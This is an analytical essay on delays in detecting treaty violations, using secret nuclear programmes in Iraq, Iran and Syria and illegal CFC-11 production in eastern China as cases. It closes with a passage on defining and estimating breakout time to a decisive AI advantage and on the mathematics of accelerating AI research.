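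Inspectors first reached Tarmiya in May 1991. Iraq said the site was a transformer factory, but its power supply was far too big for one. In the same weeks a defector described a huge electromagnetic programme, and reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound where they expected to find the discs, which were magnets. From a water tower they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. They chased and photographed the trucks while Iraqi security men shot at the inspectors. Iraq declared the programme on 7 July. The inspectors had rights that no other country had ever had to accept, but they still needed years to uncover the rest. Major revelations followed the defection of General Hussein Kamel in August 1995, according to ISIS's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

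When the war began, Iraq had eight of Tarmiya's planned 70 separators running and 17 more in assembly. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Their estimate may be too short, since workers had installed the first separators at about one a month, and nobody knows whether the full set would have performed as designed. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* records that Iraq told inspectors it had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% and 685 grams at 3%. Together they contain about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3% of a significant quantity.

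### What governments knew before inspectors did

In Iran and Syria, intelligence services were well ahead of the inspectors. Jeffrey Lewis, in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), argues that the Iranian exile group often credited with discovering Natanz was passing on second-hand American intelligence when it named the site at a press conference in August 2002, and that the group got the plant's purpose wrong. He relies on a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs. By then, American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant for about a year from satellite images and procurement data, and the United States had given the IAEA the site's coordinates around the middle of 2002.

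The IAEA asked Iran about the site in September and arranged a visit for October, but the visit did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Building Natanz in secret had not broken Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran had to declare the plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003) pointed out. But Iran had broken the rules elsewhere. It had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it, which the IAEA established only after repeated enquiries to the supplier. By Iran's own later account, summarised in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), it had also fed uranium gas into a centrifuge at a Tehran workshop in 1999. In early 2003 it was still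 denying any such test.

The detection delay for Natanz is little more than a year if measured from the start of construction, about three years from the first centrifuge test with uranium, and about 17 years from the start of Iran's centrifuge research in 1985.

American, British and French intelligence agencies then looked for a second plant, reasoning that Iran would not make bomb material at Natanz with inspectors present. Analysts noticed missiles near a mountain outside Qom and, while trying to work out what the missiles protected, saw excavation on satellite images, according to the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*. The excavation alone did not prove that Iran was building an enrichment plant, and the three governments wanted irrefutable evidence before going public. A British official compared the wait to staking out a building.

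An official said in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that the three governments had known of the site "for several years". When they learned that Iran knew the site had been discovered, they prepared a briefing for the IAEA. Iran sent the agency a vaguely worded letter on 21 September 2009, before they could give it. The three governments briefed the IAEA on 24 September and announced the plant the next day.

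Iran said that it started building the enrichment plant in the second half of 2007. That date helped its legal case, because in March 2007 it had renounced a stricter rule requiring it to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. The IAEA held in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) that the rule still bound Iran. It also had images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* put the start of the enrichment plant between January 2006 and June 2007. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2019), a Washington think tank, concluded from Iranian documents seized by Israel in 2018 that construction began as early as 2002 and that Iran had intended the plant for weapons-grade uranium. If construction did begin in 2002, inspectors learned of the site seven years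 later.

At Al Kibar, suspicions took much longer to confirm. The CIA and its partners traced contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and Syria back to about 1997, according to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). By 2003 they judged the contacts to be probably nuclear but did not know the location of any work. In 2005 they learned the region, searched satellite images of it and found a large building near the Euphrates. The building had no power lines or visible cooling system, and Syria had hidden its distinctive outline behind light walls and a false roof. In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs that showed a reactor vessel under construction inside.

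Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, said that the pipes Syria laid to the river that spring would have revealed the reactor even without the photographs. Lewis, who reproduces the speech in *Hayden on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), distrusts such flattering accounts. If Hayden was right, the photographs gave only a few months' extra warning. Those months still mattered, because American officials thought the reactor was weeks or months from operating when Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007.

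The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said in remarks quoted by VOA that Syria had a duty to report the reactor at the planning stage. The IAEA saw the American evidence only in April 2008, after Syria had demolished the ruins and buried the site. The Bush administration said it had kept quiet because it feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate.

Which of the two delays matters depends on who has to respond. Israel acted alone at Al Kibar, so its own knowledge was enough. The United States wanted Russian and Chinese support for sanctions over Fordow, but it shared the intelligence with Russia only in the week of the announcement. On the day of the announcement, American officials said China was still absorbing it.

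### Years of construction as a safety margin

None of the four programmes had produced enough material for a bomb when outsiders discovered them, because the plants had also taken years to build. At Natanz, the clearest example, Iran had installed just over 100 of the 1,000 centrifuges planned for its pilot plant when ElBaradei visited. Even with all 1,000 running, the pilot plant would have needed about six years to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, assuming 0.9 SWU a year from each IR-1 centrifuge. The danger was the commercial plant next door, which was to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges. The Arms Control Association estimated at the time that it could supply at least 25 bombs a year, although the IR-1's later performance suggests eight or nine. Iran did not plan to install the first of those centrifuges until 2005, and large-scale enrichment began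 in February 2007.

Fordow was closer to completion but still empty, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The White House official described this as the right number for a bomb or two a year. The plant could reach that rate only if Iran fed it low-enriched uranium, in which case a bomb would take six or seven months. Starting from natural uranium, a bomb would take about two years. Iran's low-enriched uranium was at Natanz, under IAEA seals and cameras, so removing it would probably have raised the alarm before Fordow could enrich enough for a bomb. Heinonen warned of this combination of declared material and a smaller secret plant, which is faster than a wholly secret programme but exposes the violator to ordinary inspections.

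Al Kibar had the least time left before start-up. Even after start-up, Syria would have had to run the reactor long enough to make plutonium and then extract it from the used fuel before it could build a bomb. American intelligence agencies had found no extraction plant in the area. They had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, although they could think of no other purpose for the reactor.

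Inspectors learned of the four programmes roughly nine, one, three and seven years after work began, an average of five. If a response takes six months and breakout takes one year, the probability formula from the first section gives inspectors with that mean delay a 10% chance of detecting a violation early enough to complete the response before breakout. If breakout takes six years because the violator has to build the plant first, the chance is about 67%.

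Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and these four probably make inspectors look better at detection than they are. A war stopped Iraq's programme before anyone had identified it, so without the invasion of Kuwait, inspectors might have learned of it from a nuclear test. Heinonen lists other programmes that went unnoticed for years, including the Soviet Union's centrifuges and South Africa's bombs. South Africa built its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and dismantled them before the IAEA saw them.

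Timely detection also did not guarantee a successful response. Natanz came to light more than four years before it began large-scale enrichment, yet by September 2009 it held about 8,000 centrifuges in defiance of several Security Council resolutions. Discovery did bring the plant under inspection, which changed the risk from sneak-out to breakout. The construction margin also shrinks with experience. A country that already has spare centrifuges and a stock of 60% uranium, as Iran did by 2025, needs only a small hall and a few weeks.

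### Finding plants sooner

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program led the IAEA's board in 1992 to ask states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the new rule an unreported building site is itself a violation, much as the 1946 board of consultants had wanted, so inspectors can object years before the plant opens. Iran accepted the rule only in February 2003, after Natanz had become public, and renounced it four years later.

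The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997, addresses the problem exposed at Tuwaitha. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors visit places outside its declared plants at short notice. A state hiding a plant then has to hide or explain everything that supplies it. But the protocol is voluntary. Iran made declarations under it in 2004 and let inspectors visit its mines. By November 2009 the IAEA could no longer use the protocol there, and could confirm the absence of plutonium-extraction work at only two facilities.

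Environmental sampling helps inspectors learn what a building was used for. They wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories look for microscopic particles of uranium, whose composition shows whether the uranium is enriched. Cleaning rarely removes every particle. In 2003 waste samples from a Tehran laboratory contained traces of a uranium compound that Iran said it had never made, and Iran then admitted to experiments. That year it also refused to allow sampling at its centrifuge workshop and renovated part of the building to prevent detection. But sampling requires access to a site and uranium to detect there, so it could not have exposed the enrichment plant at Fordow or the reactor at Al Kibar before they started up.

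Purchases can raise suspicion earlier, sometimes before a site exists. In 2002 American intelligence learned that North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria, five years before the photographs. Such leads seldom reveal the plant's location, but they give satellites and agents something to look for. A careful buyer can avoid leaving them, as Iraq did. Its programme used goods that any laboratory could order without a licence, and it had European foundries cast the magnets' iron cores in a crude form that would not raise suspicion, then finished them at home. This kept the programme secret until after the war, according to *EMIS Procurement* (Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks). Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities alone should have alerted somebody.

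### Whether AI will help the hider more

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and those that help others find it. AI could replace scarce experts, help design centrifuge cascades and, together with 3D printing, reduce the need for suspicious imports. It could also help inspectors search satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast.

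They give each side a score. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, reflecting their judgement that detection now has a clear lead. The gap between the scores, concealment minus detection, sets the chance that a secret programme is discovered:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

The chance of detection is 98% when detection leads concealment by ten points and 12% when it trails by ten. It never falls below 10%, because someone might always defect or make a mistake. Concealment improves continuously along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in jumps, as it has after past crises, gaining five points in year three and four in year seven. An ambitious alternative adds 12 points in year one and 10 in each of years three and six, and makes the detectors more sensitive to the gap between detection and concealment. Each year there is a 5% chance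 that a state somewhere in the world starts a secret programme.

The simulations give these expected numbers of undetected programmes over ten years.

| Initial doubling time of concealment technology | Ordinary detection upgrades | Ambitious detection upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Better detectors almost eliminate the risk if concealment improves slowly, but make hardly any difference if it improves fast. In another version of the model, states become up to four times as likely to attempt a secret programme when they see that concealment is far ahead of detection. With the fastest improvement in concealment, that version gives 1.44 undetected programmes in a decade with ordinary detector upgrades and 0.90 with ambitious ones. Allison and Herzog conclude that if concealment improves this fast, governments would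 gain more from restricting the technology, for instance through export controls or limits on access to model weights, or from reducing states' reasons to want a bomb, than from better detectors.

Most of this follows from the date on which the concealment score overtakes the detection score. After that, the model adds about 0.045 undetected programmes a year. In the slow case with ordinary upgrades, this happens after 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years produce the total of 0.17. In the fast case, concealment is bound to overtake detection because its score can reach 120, while detection stops at 82 even with ambitious upgrades. AI also speeds up only concealment in the model. Detection receives the same upgrades on the same dates whether AI improves slowly or explosively, although Allison and Herzog themselves describe AI tools that inspectors could use. An agency slowed by budgets and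 sovereignty disputes might well fall behind in this way, but the simulations assume that it does, so they can't be evidence for it.

The 5% rate is also uncertain. It is based on an assumption that ten technically capable states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a programme. As a check, Allison and Herzog count two new programmes discovered between 1991 and 2024, Iran's and Syria's. That gives about 6% a year, but excludes any programmes that nobody found. One of their sensitivity results also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fast cases, but their formula gives a reduction of about 6%.

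A larger limitation for judging timely detection is that the model leaves out detection delay. It records only whether a programme is detected, so a plant found while it is still an empty hall, as at Fordow, counts the same as one found after it has made enough material for its first bomb. AI could shorten construction without making plants easier to hide, and the model would show no change in risk.

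## Illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China

Inspectors took an average of five years to learn of the four secret nuclear programmes. Illegal CFC-11 production in China went unnoticed abroad for about as long, although the gas drifted across the Pacific, where any laboratory with good enough instruments could measure it.

Rich countries had to stop making CFC-11, which blows the bubbles in insulating foam, by 1996, and developing countries, including China, by 2010. Governments then reported less than 500 tonnes of production a year worldwide, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's fact sheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, by Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues, mentions two possible reasons for foam makers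 to keep buying it: the main legal substitute, HCFC-141b, was becoming scarcer, and builders wanted more insulation. Chinese factory staff later told investigators that CFC-11 was also cheaper and worked better.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The production ban takes effect in developing countries |
| November 2011 to October 2012 | One company in Shandong province makes 1,102 tonnes |
| 2013 | Global emissions begin to rise |
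| 2015 | Local inspectors discover the Shandong company's production |
| 16 May 2018 | Scientists report the global rise in *Nature* |
| June and July 2018 | Campaigners name factories to the Chinese government, then publish their findings |
| August 2018 | Chinese inspectors search 1,172 companies |
| 22 May 2019 | Scientists trace much of the rise to Shandong and Hebei provinces |
| 2019 | Global emissions return to their level before 2013 |
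| February 2021 | Scientists report the fall |

Scientists took five years and four months from the start of 2013 to show publicly that somebody was probably making CFC-11, and another year to show where much of it came from.

### A slower decline

CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about 50 years. When the illegal emissions began, the air already held more than five million tonnes, almost all of it from before the ban. Natural processes were destroying roughly 100,000 tonnes a year, while old foam and cooling equipment were leaking about 54,000, so the total was shrinking. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimates that emissions in 2014–2016 were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002–2012. That increase slowed the fall in concentration but was too small to reverse it.

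The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.1 a year from 2015 to 2017, compared with a forecast 2.5. One part per trillion of CFC-11 in the atmosphere is about 24,000 tonnes, so the extra emissions would slow the decline by about 0.53 parts per trillion a year. The instruments could detect this change because they measured each year's global average to within 0.1 or 0.2 parts per trillion. But even before the illegal production, the annual rate of decline varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 parts per trillion.

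A rough calculation shows how long such a change takes to stand out. Suppose the years vary independently and somebody compares the average of n years after the rise with the ten years before it. The change reaches k standard deviations when

0.53 = k × 0.3 × √(1/n + 1/10).

Detecting the source at three standard deviations, a cautious standard of proof, takes about four years. Detecting a source half as large would take ten years, even at two standard deviations.

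Montzka's team presented the slowdown at scientific meetings in 2016, about when this calculation suggests it would have become noticeable. They were still asking whether changes in the atmosphere could explain it. Air that returns from the stratosphere has lost some of its CFC-11, so if the winds bring less of it down, the concentration near the ground falls more slowly even without new emissions. The winds had been unusual, with a strong El Niño in late 2015 and early 2016. The team ran two detailed models of the atmosphere with the recorded winds. The modeled decline in CFC-11 after 2012 was too fast without extra emissions and too slow with them, so changes in the winds might account for as much as half of the estimated increase.

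The other innocent explanation was that the gas was leaking from old foam. The CFC-11 held in existing products worldwide, called the bank, was an estimated 1.42 million tonnes in 2008. If an extra 1% of the bank had escaped each year, it would have added about as much gas as the illegal production did. Nobody measures these leaks directly. Scientists had expected CFC-11 to decline faster after 2002 as the foam ran out of gas, but the rate of decline stayed constant for a decade. After that, a further departure from the forecast probably looked less suspicious than it does now.

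NOAA calculated that old foam could explain the whole record only if its leakage rate had doubled in ten years, from 3.5% to 7%. Demolishing old buildings might release more gas, but the increase should have come gradually and mainly from rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. American emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014.

Two other measurements pointed to a new source. Air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres, so emissions in the north leave more of the gas there. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres grew by half after 2012, and none of the models reproduced this growth with constant emissions. Polluted air from eastern Asia already brought high levels of other industrial gases to the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii every autumn, and from 2013 CFC-11 levels there rose and fell with the levels of those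 gases.

*Nature* received the paper on 7 November 2017 and published it six months later. Most of the delay had come earlier, while the signal became distinguishable from natural variation and the scientists examined explanations other than illegal production.

### Tracing the gas to two provinces

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which province a gas came from. To identify the province, scientists need stations close enough to detect a plume before it mixes with cleaner air. They also need frequent measurements, because a plume may pass within hours. Two stations lie downwind of eastern China, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

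A transport model traces each plume back to the places it might have come from. Adcock and colleagues used one to study air sampled in Taiwan. For each sample, they released 30,000 imaginary particles and followed them backwards along the recorded winds for 12 days. They tracked where the particles came within 100 metres of the ground, where a factory could have added gas to the sample. With thousands of measurements taken in different winds, scientists can work out which map of emissions best reproduces the high and low readings.

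In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from two island stations to estimate emissions. They found that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes. All four models they used placed the largest increases in Shandong and Hebei, but could not locate sources within a province.

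Rigby and colleagues estimated the global increase over the same period at 11,000 or 17,000 tonnes a year, depending on the method, so eastern China accounted for roughly 40 to 60% of it. They wrote "at least" 40 to 60% because the stations receive little air from the rest of China. A later international report, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), gave the share as 60%, plus or minus 40. The evidence for a large source in eastern China is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact share.

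The Taiwanese samples offered a partly independent check. Adcock and colleagues collected 135 of them in the springs of 2014 to 2018 and found on average 3% more CFC-11 than in clean air. To turn this into an emission rate, they used other gases that rose and fell with CFC-11 and whose emissions somebody had already estimated:

CFC-11 emissions = slope × emissions of the other gas × (molecular weight of CFC-11 / molecular weight of the other gas)

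The slope is the amount by which CFC-11 rises for each unit of the other gas. If CFC-11 rose by 3 parts per trillion for every 100 of dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, then one published estimate of China's dichloromethane emissions, 318,000 tonnes a year, would imply about 15,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Another estimate, 455,000 tonnes, would imply 22,000. Errors in these emissions estimates carry over to the CFC-11 figure, so Adcock and colleagues averaged over several gases. They estimated that China emitted 19,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 7,000 with an uncertainty of 5,000. The increase matches Rigby's, but this is weaker support than it looks because the Taiwanese samples began only in 2014 and the figures for earlier years came from other studies.

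The stations at Gosan and Hateruma had been recording the plumes all along. An annual search of their data for banned gases might have revealed the increase by 2015 or 2016, although a single year's estimate would have been less certain than the four-year average.

### Evidence on the ground

After the *Nature* paper appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, took only weeks to find companies using CFC-11. It contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and chemical suppliers through online trading platforms. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using the gas, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). In June 2018 the EIA gave the Chinese government a list of companies, and in July it published *Blowing It* (2018), which described the use of CFC-11 as common practice across the industry. Laboratory tests later detected CFC-11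 in every foam sample from three of the companies.

EIA estimated China's resulting emissions at 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year, enough to explain most of the global rise. This estimate is less reliable than the factory evidence because it extrapolates from a small, non-random sample of companies. But the inquiries produced accounts from people who said they were using the gas and explained why, which air measurements couldn't provide.

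Local officials had known about some illegal production for years. In 2015, inspectors in Shandong discovered that one company had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 in less than a year. In 2017 Shao Changying, an official in the province's environmental protection office, wrote in the journal *Polyurethane Industry* that many Shandong companies had illegally bought or used CFC-11. He blamed cheap production and the low risk of punishment. His article appeared a year before a paper in *Nature* raised the alarm globally.

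The detection delay therefore depended on who was looking. Local inspectors found a large case within about three years of its end, and a phone or an internet connection was enough to find more. Outside China, nobody seems to have looked for illegal factories until atmospheric measurements gave them a reason to.

### China's dispute and its crackdown

The Chinese environment ministry accepted that illegal production existed but disputed its scale. Its spokesman, Liu Youbin, said in May 2019 that investigations had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in foam. The government said officials had uncovered 14 cases of illegal production between 2010 and mid-2018. Inspectors found the gas at only 10 of the 1,172 companies they checked in August 2018. They seized 129.9 tonnes, less than 2% of the extra amount that Rigby's team thought eastern China was emitting each year.

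Two Chinese scientists gave Caixin more specific objections. One of them, Yao Bo of the China Meteorological Administration, said there were too few stations and that the estimate could be off by nearly half. But the published estimate was already 7,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 3,000, and the true figure could have been higher as well as lower. Even the low end of that range, 4,000 extra tonnes a year, would have been a serious breach.

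Hu Jianxin, of Peking University, asked where so much gas could have gone. If making foam releases a tenth of the gas at once, 7,000 tonnes of emissions imply about 70,000 tonnes of illegal use. China's entire production quota for HCFC-141b, the legal alternative, was only a little over 60,000 tonnes. The estimate depends heavily on the release rate, for which Adcock and colleagues cite about 4% for foam in appliances and 25% for foam sprayed onto buildings. At 25%, the illegal use would be 28,000 tonnes, still almost half the legal quota. A black market that large is surprising but possible if, as EIA's contacts said, the practice was common.

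Concealment may explain some of the gap between the seizures and the atmospheric estimates. Workers at a factory in Hebei told EIA that they received warnings of inspections and hid their materials. Production may also have fallen before the inspectors arrived. Factories that make CFC-11 often also make CFC-12, and they use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's CFC-12 emissions dropped suddenly in about 2016 and its carbon tetrachloride emissions fell in about 2017. If those gases came from the illegal factories, production was already declining before the alarm of May 2018, while foam makers kept using stored CFC-11.

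The scientific dispute eased. Yao co-wrote the 2021 report that attributed a large part of the rise to eastern China, and Hu sat on its advisory group. Yao is also a lead author on the chapter about ozone-depleting gases in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), whose full version is due at the end of the year.

The Chinese government began dismantling illegal plants and punishing companies that used the gas before there was agreement on the numbers, and months before Rigby's team identified the provinces. EIA reported that the plastics industry's association urged its members to boycott illegal blowing agents. Global emissions were still about 70,000 tonnes in 2018. In 2019 they fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, returning to the level of 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China that year were 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017, accounting for about 60% (±30 percentage points)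 of the global fall.

The response took roughly a year, from the *Nature* paper to the first year of normal emissions. Because the related gases dropped early, it is hard to say how much of the return to normal was due to the alarm, but foam makers ended their large-scale use of CFC-11 only after the alarm was raised. The response was also unusually easy because the violators appear to have been small, unlicensed factories that the Chinese government gained little by protecting, whereas Iran and Syria would have had to give up programmes of their own.

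### The cost of the delay

The harm to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of illegal gas released, which Chipperfield and colleagues put at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes up to 2019. The lower figure assumes that, without illegal production, emissions would have followed their 2002 to 2012 trend. The higher figure uses an industry inventory in which leaks from old products fall much faster, so more of the observed emissions must come from new production.

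That amount delays the global ozone layer's return to its 1980 level by 0.4 to 1.3 years, and the Antarctic ozone hole's recovery by 0.5 to 3.1 years. The ozone loss from the illegal gas peaks at about 0.1% globally and about 1% over the Antarctic in September.

The delay to global ozone recovery is proportional to emissions, at about three years per million tonnes of CFC-11. The illegal emissions averaged 15,000 to 55,000 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2019, so each year of them delayed recovery by two to nine weeks. Finding the factories in 2015 instead of 2018, and stopping them just as quickly once found, would have brought recovery forward by seven weeks to six months.

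The larger danger was that the emissions would continue. Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, simulated three futures with the same weather. The table shows when the ozone hole returns to its 1980 state in each simulation.

| Measure of the ozone hole | Emissions decline as expected | Illegal foam production phased out over ten years | Emissions stay at 67,000 tonnes a year |
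|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ozone level | 2063 | 2065 | 2078 |
| Area of the hole | 2067 | 2069 | 2085 |
| Total mass of missing ozone | 2067 | 2069 | 2083 |

Illegal production delays ozone recovery by two years if it ends within ten years, and by 15 to 18 years if emissions continue. The last column is a pessimistic case because leaks from old foam will shrink, so total emissions could stay at 67,000 tonnes a year only if illegal production kept growing to replace them.

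A fairer comparison is with illegal emissions continuing at their average rate from 2020 to 2065, when Dhomse's team expects the ozone hole to largely disappear. That would have delayed global recovery by a further two to eight years. The actual emissions lasted eight of a possible 54 years, so stopping them in 2019 prevented about 85% of the damage, even though they were discovered more than five years late.

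Most of the CFC-11 used in foam stays there at first and escapes over decades, so some of the harm is still to come. Foam and other products in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than they would have without the illegal production. If all of it escapes, it will delay global recovery by about another four months. The 2018 crackdown could not remove the gas already in these products, but careful disposal of the foam could still keep some of it from escaping.

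Two legal sources of emissions are larger, and even perfect detection of illegal factories would not reduce them. The CFCs left in old products could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years if nobody collects them, according to *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts*. The Montreal Protocol also lets companies use ozone-depleting gases as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) project that 3.6% will escape between 2024 and 2100, which could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years (summarised in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*).

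The damage from the illegal production is too small to see in any one year's ozone hole. NOAA (2026) attributed this year's greater ozone loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

### Regions without stations

Nobody has located the rest of the global rise. Rigby's team found no significant increase in the few other regions with suitable measurements. The 2021 report gives regional estimates only for East Asia, the United States, Australia, India and Europe, leaving out Africa, South America and the Middle East. Within China, the stations at Gosan and Hateruma cover only the part where about a third of the population lives.

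The missing emissions could have come from CFC-11 made in China and released abroad, rather than from production in another country. EIA thought it likely that Chinese suppliers had exported the gas already mixed into polyols, one of the liquid ingredients of foam. Customers abroad would then have released some of it in their own factories. Air measurements record where a gas escapes, so they cannot distinguish these releases from local production. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, issued on the day of the 2019 attribution, called for tracking controlled substances through the supply chain as well as for more monitoring.

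In November 2018 the treaty's members had asked their scientific panel for a report on the emissions, and in March 2019 China hosted an international seminar on compliance. Monitoring has not kept up since. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11, had fallen, but noted that estimates based on air measurements had been lacking for the years after 2020. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

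Emissions from an illegal producer in a region without stations would show up only in the global average. At 6,500 tonnes a year, half the increase that caused alarm in 2018, they could continue for a decade before they clearly stood out from natural variation, and scientists would still have to locate the source.

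## How quickly a stronger AI model could become a decisive advantage

Iran's breakout time was measured up to a fixed quantity of uranium. The equivalent end point for AI would be a decisive capability, meaning an advantage that the other parties can no longer undo. But no treaty defines such a capability, and estimates of AI breakout time differ partly because forecasters use different end points.

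### Where to stop the clock

The easiest endpoint to measure is an amount of compute, the computing power that goes into training a model. The European Union's AI Act already uses one, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Analysts often count compute in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. A developer with 100,000 of them would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days, 10²⁶ in about a month and 10²⁷ in just under ten months.

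For a large developer, a compute limit is only a tripwire, and better software gradually makes it less useful. If new algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. A party could then train it without breaking the limit.

The automation of AI research is a more meaningful endpoint. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls it the "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Reaching that point, like enriching enough uranium for a bomb, does not yet produce a weapon, but the remaining steps might go too fast for anyone to respond.

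Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a lower threshold in its safety policy. It is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. If so, breakout time measured to this threshold has already ended, yet Anthropic has no advantage that its rivals can't undo.

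A military or cyber capability is the endpoint closest to what an agreement would be meant to prevent, but it is also the hardest to define. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security experts, leaves open whether a decisive advantage is possible. In its hypothetical example, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century, and missile submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. Even then, the advantage would become decisive only once enough sensors were in the sea and the other side had found no countermeasure. Inspectors who looked only at the AI model could not tell when that had happened.

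### The condition for accelerating progress

The argument for speed starts from a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the loop that improves only software from those that also require better chips or more of them. The software loop matters most for breakout, because chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide. If the software loop speeds up by itself on a fixed stock of chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

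A feedback loop does not have to accelerate. Easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate*, from the research organisation where Davidson works, discusses when the loop wins this race. A simple version fits in one formula. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. The effort needed for each successive doubling then grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research, each doubling also doubles the research workforce. Each doubling therefore takes

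2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If r is less than 1, they slow down.

This assumes that research needs only researchers. They also need compute to test their ideas, and with a fixed stock of chips, compute doesn't grow with the workforce. Suppose doubling the workforce alone multiplies research effort by only 2^a, with a between 0 and 1. The exponent becomes 1/r − a, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/a. If labour and compute matter equally, a is one half and r has to exceed 2.

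The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took one month.

| Doublings of software per doubling of research effort (r) | Labour alone is enough (a = 1) | Labour and compute matter equally (a = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 57 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 35 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 2.7 months | 6 months |

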